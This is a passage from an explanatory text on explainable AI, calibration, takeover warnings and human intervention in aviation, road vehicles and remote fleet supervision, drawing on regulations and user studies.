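The automatic functions in the accidents described earlier all followed rules that engineers had written. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle cut the power because the aircraft met four conditions, and an instructor could have taught pilots those conditions in a few minutes. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and it has no such list of conditions. Developers give it examples, and a training program changes the numbers until the network's answers are close enough to the right ones.

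A neural network that judges airports might learn to treat a crosswind as more serious when the runway is wet. No line of code would contain that rule, and the developers might not know the network had learned it. Boeing could have described MCAS to pilots in a paragraph, but the developers of a neural network may be unable to write a similar description of their system.

EASA's Concept Paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, notes that this opaqueness makes learned models harder to verify than rule-based software. Researchers are still building learned models for air traffic control. Mehmeti and Gigante (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, argue that controllers' trust in such systems depends closely on explanations.

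Some learned models are easier to read than others. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a person can follow a small one from top to bottom. But more readable models can be less accurate. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of model for detecting cyberattacks on drones. A single decision tree classified 77 percent of cases correctly, and the best model, which combines many trees, classified 81 percent. A tree small enough for an operator to memorize would probably be less accurate than either.

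### What each method would show a pilot

Suppose a neural network now runs the diversion assistant from the earlier example, which recommended Eastport over Northfield.

| Method | How it works | What the pilot might see |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Measures how strongly the output responds to each part of an image | Camera picture of a runway, with the most influential areas highlighted |
| Feature weights | Divides responsibility for the output among the inputs | "Crosswind −40, wet runway −20" |
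| Counterfactual | Finds a small change in the inputs that would change the output | "Northfield if crosswind below 20" |
| Displayed plan | Draws what the system intends to do | Route to Eastport, with turns and descent |
| Ordinary language | A language model writes a summary | "Northfield has a strong crosswind and a wet runway" |

Saliency maps suit systems that interpret camera images. If a landing aid's map highlighted a road beside the airport, the pilot would have good reason to distrust the aid. A map that highlights the runway is less informative, because it doesn't show whether the network recognized the runway markings or just a gray strip surrounded by grass. Engineers can examine hundreds of these maps, but a pilot has little time to study one during final approach.

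Feature weights take more arithmetic. A common method, SHAP, averages the effect of each input over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the assistant scores Northfield at 80 out of 100 in good conditions. The crosswind alone would cut the score to 50, the wet runway alone would cut it to 70, and together they cut it to 20. The crosswind therefore costs 30 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second. The wet runway costs 10 or 30:

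**crosswind: (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40 points**

**wet runway: (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20 points**

The two weights add up to the 60 points that Northfield lost, but they don't show that each problem makes the other worse. If the runway dried, the score would rise by 30, from 20 to 50, but a pilot who reads "wet runway −20" would expect it to rise by only 20.

A counterfactual avoids this difficulty by giving the pilot one specific fact to check. The search for a counterfactual has to exclude impossible changes, so Nguyen and colleagues allowed only values that occur in real data and had the software report when it found no valid answer. Several counterfactuals may also be correct. The assistant might choose Northfield if the wind dropped or if the runway dried, and a pilot told only about the wind may not think to ask about the runway.

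A displayed plan doesn't include the reasons for it, but an expert can often judge the plan directly. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent whose plans come with a history that controllers can replay. For each predicted conflict between aircraft, the history shows how the agent classified the problem, which strategy it chose from a ranked library, and how the flight plans changed. Because the agent works by choosing from that library, the history can record its actual steps. A neural network's calculations aren't divided into steps like these, so most methods for explaining one have to reconstruct its reasons afterwards.

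### Convincing but wrong

A reconstruction can be wrong in a way that the user can't see. It may give good reasons that the system didn't use, and so hide bad reasoning that the pilot could have spotted in an accurate explanation.

People can also come up with a false explanation themselves. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawk, an agent that controls simulated traffic and never plans beyond its next instruction. Controllers could judge whether its past instructions were consistent with a plan. A controller who concluded that Hawk had a plan might wait for a step that Hawk had never planned.

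To test validity, Nguyen and colleagues used a deletion test. They ranked the inputs by feature weight, replaced the most important ones with values drawn from the training data, and measured how far the model's original answer lost support:

**drop = original probability − average probability after the replacement**

They repeated this for the top one to five inputs and averaged the drops. In an invented example, a model gives a 90 percent probability that a drone is under attack. Replacing the top input lowers this to 60 percent, and replacing the top two, three, four and five lowers it to 48, 40, 36 and 36. The average drop is:

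**(30 + 42 + 50 + 54 + 54) ÷ 5 = 46 percentage points**

That figure means little unless it is compared with the effect of replacing randomly chosen inputs. If random replacements caused an average drop of 5 points, the weights would have identified what the model relied on, but if they caused a drop of 40, the ranking would be nearly useless.

Even a good score has limits, because a replacement value that is realistic by itself may not fit the rest of the data, and a model can behave oddly when given a combination that could never occur. The test also checks only the weights, so if a language model turns them into sentences, the developer has to test those too. The sentences can leave out an important input or add a cause that the weights don't support.

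### Reporting limits instead of reasons

A system that cannot give reliable reasons may still be able to report when it is likely to be wrong. EASA asks for this in addition to explanations. Its objectives require a developer to design the system so that it can:

- indicate its confidence in each output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04);
- monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers have shown that it works (EXP-05);
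- monitor whether its outputs stay within their performance limits (EXP-06) and whether its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07).

Objective EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include procedures for responding to what these monitors report. EXP-19 requires that users get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the problem. Boeing said a checklist needs an alert, and a domain warning about the faulty altimeter could have provided one on the Turkish Airlines flight.

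EXP-05 covers both the range of each input and its distribution. Suppose the assistant's training data included crosswinds of up to 35 knots and many icy runways, but never a strong crosswind on an icy runway. A range check would pass that combination because each value falls within its training range, but a check on the distribution should flag it.

Such a check might also have flagged the altimeter reading of −8 feet, because it didn't fit the aircraft's other measurements. But a false reading that looks plausible would pass both checks.

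### What should "55 percent" mean?

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. In an invented example, an assistant estimates the chance that an aircraft will land on its first attempt, and the assistant's developers compare the estimates with the outcomes of 340 approaches.

| Assistant's estimate | Approaches | Landed first time | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
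| 95% | 200 | 188 | 94% | 1 point |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 55% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 25 points |

A common summary weights each gap by the number of approaches:

**(200 × 1 + 100 × 10 + 40 × 25) ÷ 340 ≈ 6.5 points**

An average error of 6.5 points sounds tolerable, but it is small mainly because most of the approaches were easy. The assistant is least accurate in the difficult cases, where pilots most need the figure. Suppose a crew has fuel for two attempts and, for simplicity, each attempt has the same independent chance of success:

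**if 55 percent is right: 1 − 0.45² ≈ 80 percent chance of landing**

**if the true figure is 30 percent: 1 − 0.70² = 51 percent**

A crew might accept a 30 percent risk and refuse a 55 percent one. The developers could correct the display to show 30 percent whenever the network calculated 55, but the correction would be accurate only in conditions like those of the test.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. Of the 340 aircraft, 270 landed on the first attempt, so an assistant that gave every approach a 79 percent chance of doing so would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing an airport.

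The research on confidence displays is mixed. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which confidence displays improved people's reliance on AI, but warns that models can be wrong with high confidence. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles described earlier, confidence labels had no overall benefit.

### Trials with pilots

Most trials with pilots and controllers have used conventional software or simulated advice, so they are better evidence of how professionals use explanations than of whether a neural network can provide good ones.

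In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA flight planner with 12 airline pilots. Each pilot acted as a ground operator who had to find diversion airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The planner, a conventional algorithm, recommended an airport without explanation, with the probability of landing on the first attempt, or with both the probability and the reasons behind it.

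| How often pilots looked at other options | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk diversions | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk diversions | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The pilots used the probability to decide which aircraft needed their attention, a sensible use of limited time. Adding reasons made almost no difference to what they checked, although their trust was highest when reasons were included. The paper's abstract reports that agreement with the planner also rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant.

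Every recommendation in the trial was the best available by the planner's calculations, so the trial couldn't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad one.

NASA later put the planner on an electronic flight bag, the portable computer that pilots use for charts and documents. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe sliders that let pilots change the weight of each factor and see how the recommendations changed. A user of an earlier version had complained of not always knowing "what the tool was prioritizing". Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the planner and three without it. They clearly preferred having it, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust were no different with it than without it.

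The German Aerospace Center got a similar result with an advisory system for normal flights. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes a test with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Half saw additional explanations, including data sources and a confidence level. Ternus had written the advice in advance, so no AI was involved.

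The two groups' trust differed significantly on only one question. In the second scenario, pilots with explanations were more likely to feel they had enough information to trust the system adequately. Yet 14 of the 18 wanted more detail. They particularly valued knowing where the data came from and wanted to know how old it was, but were unsure what to do with the confidence level. Several forgot that they could tap a message to open its explanation, so explanations provided only on request may go unread.

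Zhang and colleagues tested hints meant to help pilots reach their own decisions. In their study, 32 professional pilots made diversion decisions with recommendations, continuous hints, both, or neither. The hints marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight and never named a best choice. Pilots with hints thought more about matters the software didn't cover. Those with both hints and recommendations decided faster, probably because they already knew the local conditions when the recommendation appeared and didn't have to work backward from it.

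### Trials with controllers

In November 2026, Procter and colleagues reported early findings from sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and a second agent, Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon calculates the best combination of plans for all the aircraft. Neither is a machine-learning system. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision, listed recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes.

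The aircraft marked on the display helped controllers find Hawk's mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as a hazard because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and that the slower aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". At other times, even with the display, they could not understand Hawk's decisions, such as why it kept steering one aircraft that should have gone back to its own route.

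Controllers found Falcon harder to follow, although its display showed them more. One said of the display, "it is a lot to interpret". An optimizer that weighs every aircraft at once can be as hard for its users to follow as a neural network. The controllers trusted an agent according to how well it controlled traffic, and the display mainly helped them see when it did so badly.

The European project TAPAS also tested explanations with Spanish controllers, using two prototypes with AI features. According to CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, user acceptance was "impressive", but acceptance doesn't show that anyone caught more errors. The project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, compared the decisions to chess moves, some of which need no explanation while others need a lot. Beyond a certain point, he said, explanations become too complex to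 help and users have to trust the underlying logic.

### Conversation or dashboard?

The August 2026 drone study by Nguyen and colleagues did use a learned system. Its 57 participants reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second also had a dashboard with feature weights, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could get the same information by asking questions in ordinary language. A language model interpreted each question, ran the appropriate calculation and summarized the result.

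Participants made a decision before and after using the explanations, so the researchers could see when they changed their minds.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected their own mistake when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
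| Right decisions overall | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved the overall score, but the software was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who agreed every time would have scored 70 percent. The conversation group did barely better than that, and the dashboard group only slightly better. People with explanations gave up most of their correct answers when the software contradicted them, especially in the conversation group. They still rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard.

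The researchers had included alerts where the software was confidently wrong so that participants could not rely on its confidence. Participants needed experience with AI but did not need experience flying drones. Working operators might hold to their own judgment better, but they would often have less time to examine the evidence.

### Assistants shown in 2026

Several companies are already bringing AI to small aircraft. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes Merlin Pilot, which acts as a virtual safety pilot, and Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect collision hazards. PilotEye's detections are relatively easy to explain because it can show the pilot where to look, and the pilot can check through the window.

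*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes a more active assistant that Cranfield University and Rolls-Royce tested, which shuts down an overheating engine when one pilot is incapacitated. The assistant shows each checklist step with a countdown of five to ten seconds, during which the remaining pilot can stop it. The prototype follows a script and doesn't learn.

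Four professional pilots evaluated it. They disliked its spoken commentary, which could drown out more important sounds, and didn't want the assistant to switch off an engine entirely by itself. The trial was small, but the countdown is a good way to explain an action that a pilot can still prevent, because it shows what is about to happen and how long the pilot has to object.

Assistants that use language models can take several seconds to give a warning. *AIRHILT* (Garib and Kambhampaty, 2025) presents a simulator for testing assistants that warn pilots and controllers about conflicts. Its example assistant combines speech recognition, cameras, aircraft position data and a language model. In simulations of two aircraft using the same runway, the first warning took about 7.7 seconds on average, and speech recognition alone took about 5.9 seconds. If a crew had 30 seconds to act, about a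 quarter of that time would pass before anyone saw a message.

### Reliability or reasons?

Some engineers and pilots think explanations matter little. Pilots rely on an engine controller without having its decisions explained, because tests have shown that it works and it behaves as they expect. One of the four pilots in Zhang, Liu and Hußmann's *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* said he didn't interpret the exact hydraulic pressure as long as it was in the green range. All four worried much more about whether AI could handle complicated situations than about how it would explain itself. A stronger objection comes from the drone study, in which explanations made people more likely to abandon correct answers.

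The opposing argument is that tests show how a system performs on average, while a pilot has to judge one case. The same interviews also support this argument. One pilot wanted to know why a system's output differed from his own view, so that he could decide which was right.

Simple statistics show how much testing can leave open. If a system passes a series of tests without a failure, then with 95 percent confidence:

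**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests**

After 300,000 successful tests, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. But a combination of conditions that arises once in 10,000 flights would have appeared only about 30 times in those tests. For that combination, the same formula allows a failure rate of up to 10 percent, so the overall record gives little assurance to a pilot who encounters it.

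A domain warning may be more useful than a reason in such a case, because the pilot learns from it that the record doesn't apply. But it can't cover facts the system never receives. If a passenger needs a hospital and the assistant hasn't been told, it may be working normally on familiar data and still choose the wrong airport. The pilot can find the omission only by knowing what the assistant took into account.

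EASA holds that assurance must come before explainability. It calls for "learning assurance", a planned process to find and correct errors in how a model learns and to show that the model works on data it hasn't seen. "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical," EASA writes in its guidance. It still requires explanations and accepts that assurance may not make a complex network's inner design clear enough.

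That order is right, because the drone study suggests that explanations are a poor safeguard against an unreliable model. But assurance cannot cover every combination of conditions or supply facts the system lacks, so pilots will sometimes need the system's reasons to judge what it has left out.

EASA also acknowledges that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", and at first it will not accept machine learning at the two strictest levels of software assurance, which apply to functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It could accept a diversion assistant, since the pilots can choose another airport, but probably not a neural network that moved the stabilizer, as MCAS did.

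## How much warning does a person need in order to take over?

Pilots circling near an airport are already thinking about where to land, so they can use an explanation as soon as they read it. A driver who has been watching a film while the car drives itself has much more to catch up on, as does an operator responsible for nine vehicles at once. The process operators Bainbridge described used to arrive up to half an hour before a shift to learn what the plant was doing, whereas people who take over from an automated vehicle usually get only seconds.

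### What the person has to rebuild

A person who takes over has to look at the right thing, understand it, and be physically able to act. A driver may have to put down a phone and find the pedals. A remote operator already has a hand on the controls but cannot feel the vehicle braking or sliding.

These steps overlap and take different lengths of time. A driver can grab the wheel in a second or two while still working out where the other cars are. The quickest step is also the easiest to measure, so a takeover looks complete before it is.

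Startle, a reflex response to something sudden and intense such as a loud alarm, can disrupt all of this. The muscles tense and attention jumps to the source. The reflex soon passes, but surprise can last longer, because the person has to give up one picture of the situation before forming another. Startle lengthens the time the person needs to understand the situation, and may also lead to a wrong action that they then have to undo. BEA thought startle could explain the pilot's first pull on the stick on Air France 447.

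Designers therefore have to balance the risk that a gentle signal won't reach someone absorbed in a film against the risk that a very loud one will make the first few seconds useless.

### Ten seconds in a car

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, at up to 130 km/h. The version that UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, brought into force in January 2023 sets out what happens after a takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand":

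| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual signal, add a sound or a vibration, and suspend any film or game on its own screens |
| Within 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, include one that the driver can feel |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin to stop by itself if the driver has not responded, with hazard lights on |

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds. They are the shortest time it must wait for the driver, which is different from the time left before a crash. If the car can foresee the problem, such as the end of the permitted road, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, or about 36 meters per second, with the firmest braking that the regulation normally allows, the distance is:

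**36 × 10 + 36² ÷ (2 × 4) = 360 + 162 ≈ 520 meters**

For less predictable problems, the car issues a takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately, so the driver may have much less than ten seconds to take over. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

The regulation is sensible because it doesn't depend on the driver to prevent an emergency. If the driver responds late, the car will usually be slowing down, perhaps on the hard shoulder. But stopping on a motorway is also dangerous, and a car cannot alert the driver to a problem it hasn't detected.

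In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules also cover systems that still need a person to take over. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, these systems must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

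In summer 2026, the United Nations circulated a draft of one version of the rules, Regulation 185. It will not take effect if more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of being notified (United Nations, 2026). Regulation 157 would remain for other cars. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems that already have approval under the new rules.

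### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Regulation 157 requires a car to check throughout the drive that the driver is available to take over, using at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, from the previous 30 seconds. If the car can't confirm this, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later.

When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car must also confirm that the driver is paying attention before it switches the automation off. It can check whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or whether the driver's head movements are directed toward driving. This is a much better test than checking only for hands on the wheel, although the nine 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing would also have passed a test of where they were looking.

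Experiments suggest how long the remaining step takes. In 2017, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan and estimate their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer scenes, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

A driver who resumes control after ten seconds may therefore know where the nearby cars are without knowing which of them is catching up. That is probably enough to stay in lane but not to change lanes safely. The figures are only a rough guide, because the participants were watching a screen with nothing else to do, and a driver doesn't need to be able to draw the whole scene.

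The time drivers take to resume control also varies widely. In another 2017 experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people in a driving simulator either watch the road or read a magazine until the car asked them to take over. With no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest may have been able to respond sooner, since nothing forced them to hurry. Even so, a ten-second wait that suits the average driver would end before some drivers had taken control.

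Practice makes measured takeover times shorter than they would be for a driver's first real request. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, cite research in which people responded significantly faster after their first one or two takeover requests, so they gave their own participants two practice requests. This is reasonable in an experiment that compares displays, but a driver may own the car for months before getting a first request.

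After a takeover, the driver also needs to know that the automation has stopped. Regulation 157 forbids the car from switching automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. Otherwise, a driver might take over, feel the car still steering, and assume the automation was still driving.

### Does it help to give the reason?

Regulation 157's list of what the car must indicate to the driver includes the takeover request and any failure that affects the system, but not other reasons for a request, such as roadworks.

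In 2018, Moritz Körber and colleagues tested explanations given after drivers had taken over. Drivers felt they understood the system and its requests better, but their trust didn't measurably increase. Because these explanations come after the takeover, they can only prepare drivers for later requests.

Giving a reason with the request could help if the driver can tell from it where to look. "ROADWORKS AHEAD" directs attention to cones and narrow lanes. "CAMERA FAILED" means the road may be normal and the driver mainly needs to steer. Without either message, the driver has to search the whole scene for a hazard that may not be there. Reading a longer account of how the software interpreted the roadworks would take the driver's eyes off the roadworks themselves.

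### Watching nine vehicles

One person in a control room may be responsible for several vehicles. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos from three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles in a simulation of the area around Coventry, England. Each participant spent 15 minutes on each fleet size. When a vehicle seemed to be stuck, the participant assigned it to an imaginary second operator, who would take over.

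Each video had a short message, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and a timer that showed how long the vehicle had been stationary. A colored border showed the vehicle's own assessment of the risk and normally turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds.

In each session, the researchers left out the amber alert during one long stop. Without it, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

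Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a psychological pressure to act, because an unresolved situation bothers people and doing something feels more responsible than waiting. They argue that the alert relieved this pressure by reassuring people that the vehicle had detected the delay.

At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was not stopped, and that amber meant it had stopped but would probably move again. When the alert was missing, they saw a stationary vehicle with a green border. A sensible operator might well take that contradiction for a fault and call for help.

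The designers also intended the alert to draw attention to vehicles that might be stuck, but its official meaning was that the stop was probably temporary. People who saw it were less likely to interfere with a vehicle that was waiting normally, but also less likely to help one that was stuck. Each participant experienced only four stops without the alert, two of each kind, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

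The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to step in. More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The message gave the reason for the stop, but the operator had no information about whether the passengers were making progress. One participant said that as time passed, they began to doubt the stop was deliberate. Participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle or further messages. Even a message like "PASSENGER BOARDING, DOOR OPEN" would give an operator some reason to keep waiting.

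### When the message is wrong

The vehicle's message had the strongest effect. Participants helped 92 percent of the time when the vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't, which is efficient if the messages are right.

The danger is that a stuck vehicle will report a normal stop. It might mistake a row of parked cars for a traffic queue and display "Stopped In Congestion" indefinitely. If operators treated that message like any other, they would leave 94 of every 100 such vehicles where they were. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the stops it is based on were harmless, and an operator might notice that the cars ahead were empty, although one watching eight other vehicles has little time to look.

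Bogg and Birrell recommend a message that confirms normal operation and no message when the vehicle is unsure, because silence makes people more likely to step in. One advantage is that a broken data link would also produce silence and so attract attention. But this works only if the vehicle normally reports often enough for people to notice when it stops. On the 1979 flight to Cape Cod, the captain's silence alarmed nobody because he rarely replied.

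A short message is also a better way to show uncertainty than silence. "STOPPED, CAUSE UNKNOWN" would give the operator the same reason to look and would show that the link is working. Neither helps when the vehicle is wrong but reports no uncertainty. In that case, the operator needs the camera picture beside the message and enough time to compare them.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

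Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines one person can manage the "fan-out". A simple formula estimates it:

**vehicles per person = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without a person's attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the vehicle, including the time to work out what has happened.

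In the Coventry simulation, each vehicle produced a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes. Suppose that a vehicle can run for ten minutes on its own and then needs an operator for 60 seconds, 30 of which go on finding out why it stopped:

**(600 + 60) ÷ 60 = 11 vehicles**

A clear message reduces those 30 seconds to 10, so the interaction takes 40 seconds:

**(600 + 40) ÷ 40 = 16 vehicles**

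A good explanation therefore appears to let one person supervise five more vehicles. But the formula would give the same increase if the operator stopped checking whether the message was true. A company that measures only how quickly its operators deal with each vehicle couldn't tell whether the explanation had helped them or they had stopped checking it.

Unnecessary interventions reduce the number. If operators make one needless call for every real one, they attend to each vehicle about every five minutes instead of every ten, and even with the clear message the estimate falls to:

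**(300 + 40) ÷ 40 = 8.5 vehicles**

The formula also assumes that the vehicles take turns. With 11 vehicles and 60-second interactions, the operator would be busy every second of the shift, and in practice two vehicles will often need help together. Suppose there are nine, and each needs help independently for 60 seconds in every 660. When one vehicle needs attention, the chance that at least one of the other eight does too is:

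**1 − (600 ÷ 660)⁸ ≈ 53 percent**

The figure is about 40 percent when interactions last 40 seconds. A vehicle at the roadside can usually wait in a queue, but an aircraft with thirty seconds left to divert cannot.

Problems often affect several aircraft at once. A thunderstorm over one airport affects every aircraft heading there, and a software fault can affect a whole fleet. The supervisor must then attend to all of them together. A safe limit on the number of aircraft per supervisor should therefore be based on the busiest plausible few minutes, not the average workload.

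### Drones and ships

A second machine can give the operator more warning, but it can also add work. In simulated video scenarios, Andersson and Othman tested 33 people who supervised a ground vehicle while a drone flew ahead of it. The drone showed obstacles before the vehicle reached them, but its picture could be out of date by the time the vehicle arrived, and in half of the cases it conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors.

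Participants were more likely to take over when the two views conflicted, but they didn't take significantly longer to decide. They valued the drone's view despite the conflicts. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the two views. This takes very little space, and an operator who sees a clear road on one screen and a fallen tree on the other needs to know which view is newer.

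The study also compared a vehicle that issued takeover requests with one that operated without the person's input. People felt more responsible when they received requests, and their workload was no higher. Feeling responsible may help keep people's attention on the task, but it doesn't ensure that they can act well.

Supervisors of ships usually have more time. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, would meet in 12 minutes. That is long enough to read an explanation, question it and ask a colleague. But an operator on shore may need much of that time to understand the surrounding traffic and decide which ship has to give way.

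*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. The researchers found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They also distinguish a backup operator, who follows the navigation data and decides whether to take over, from a passive one, who stays on standby until the system requests help.

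The difference greatly affects the fan-out. A company can give a passive operator many more ships, because none of them needs attention until an alarm sounds. But when one does, the operator has to work out the whole situation from scratch, which makes the interaction time longer. Any failure that doesn't trigger an alarm also goes unnoticed.

### When no warning would be long enough

Some emergencies leave too little time for anyone to take over. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s therefore takes control from the pilot instead of prompting the pilot to act. It can even save a pilot who has blacked out and couldn't respond to a warning.

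A system that acts by itself can also wait longer. Suppose pulling up takes three seconds and a pilot needs another three to respond to a warning. The warning has to come six seconds before impact, when a pilot who is flying low on purpose may still be planning to pull up. An automatic system can wait until three seconds remain. By then almost any pilot who was going to act would have done so, so an activation is much less likely to be a nuisance.

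This makes the system easy to predict, so pilots can learn in advance when it will act, what it will do, and that it will then give control back. They don't need a reason on the display when the system acts, and they couldn't read one then.

Embraer's automatic take-off system is harder to judge. On the E195-E2, a twin-engine airliner, it raises the nose at the end of the take-off run and flies the first part of the climb. Pilots still steer along the runway, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. Embraer argues that the system reduces variation in pilots' technique, which could let aircraft use shorter runways or carry more. The FAA proposed requirements for it in October 2026, and Brazil certified it about a month later.

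The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, objected to Embraer's automatic takeoff system in a letter to the FAA on 27 November. *Pilots' Union Opposes Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes its complaint that the system turns the pilot into "a monitor of an automated maneuver" just when quick, skilled action may be necessary. ALPA wants pilots to be able to override the system immediately and to get both a visual and an audible alert when it malfunctions. It also asked how the system would handle an engine failure or wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. *Pilot Union Opposes Embraer's Auto Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) adds that the union was concerned about the lack of clear override procedures.

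ALPA questioned whether the system was needed. Haße (2026) reports in *US-Piloten fordern gründliche Prüfung von Embraer-Auto-Take-Off* that the union wants the FAA and Embraer to show first, from accidents, incidents and safety trends, that there is a problem to solve. That is a fair request if the system is justified by safety, but it is less relevant if the justification is commercial, because the manufacturer then only has to show that the aircraft remains safe enough.

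The pilots in this case are unlikely to be inattentive. They are alert, they know exactly when the maneuver will begin, and they can keep their hands near the controls. Their difficulty would be telling a fault from a correct response to something unusual. An airliner typically raises its nose by about three degrees per second, so reaching 15 degrees takes roughly:

**15 ÷ 3 = 5 seconds**

If the nose rises more slowly than expected, a pilot has perhaps two or three seconds to decide whether the system is failing or protecting the aircraft's speed in a gust. An alert for malfunctions would help only with faults the system can detect. For other faults, the pilot would need to see the intended nose angle beside the actual one, on the instrument pilots already watch during take-off.

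The ground collision system acts when the pilot has run out of time, whereas Embraer's system performs a task that pilots already do well and leaves them as the backup if it fails. The case for Embraer's system therefore depends partly on how quickly surprised pilots can take over during those five seconds. The FAA could ask Embraer to measure this. The MCAS tests showed that pilots in such a test should not know which failure is coming, and should face all the alerts it would cause.

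### Controls that work in time

Better information would not help a pilot who couldn't override the system. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses "intervenability" for the combination of information and controls that makes a successful intervention possible. People must be able to see the relevant part of the process, find out what they can do about it, and start, finish or reverse an intervention quickly and easily.

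Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can park by hand or tell the car to change direction sooner this time. An emergency stop button would also prevent the damage, but it would leave the car half parked.

Herrmann argues that even a driver who can stop the car should know whether it is heading for a tree because it can't recognize that kind of ground or because its camera is dirty. A car that can't recognize the ground may be safe to use everywhere except near trees, while one with a dirty camera may also fail to see children.

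Smaller interventions also need less warning, because the person has less to understand before acting. For a remote operator whose vehicle has stopped behind a broken-down truck, the choices might be:

| Intervention | What the operator has to know first |
|---|---|
| Keep the vehicle where it is | Whether it is safe to wait there |
| Approve a route that the vehicle proposes | Whether that route is clear |
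| Drive the vehicle remotely | The road layout, the speed of the traffic, and how the vehicle responds to the controls |

If remote driving is the only option, the operator has to work out the whole situation every time. If the other two options are also available, the operator can make the vehicle safe in a few seconds and then has time to decide what to do next. An aircraft can't stop and wait, so its designers have fewer such options, though a pilot can sometimes hold a steady height and heading while working out what has gone wrong.

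In Herrmann's account, the automation resumes after an intervention, and the person must be able to see clearly that it has. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle did not make this clear when it undid the first officer's correct push on the thrust levers. The crew needed either a control that kept the thrust up after they let go or an unmistakable signal that the autothrottle was about to reduce it again.

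## Who is responsible when the person in charge could not have known?

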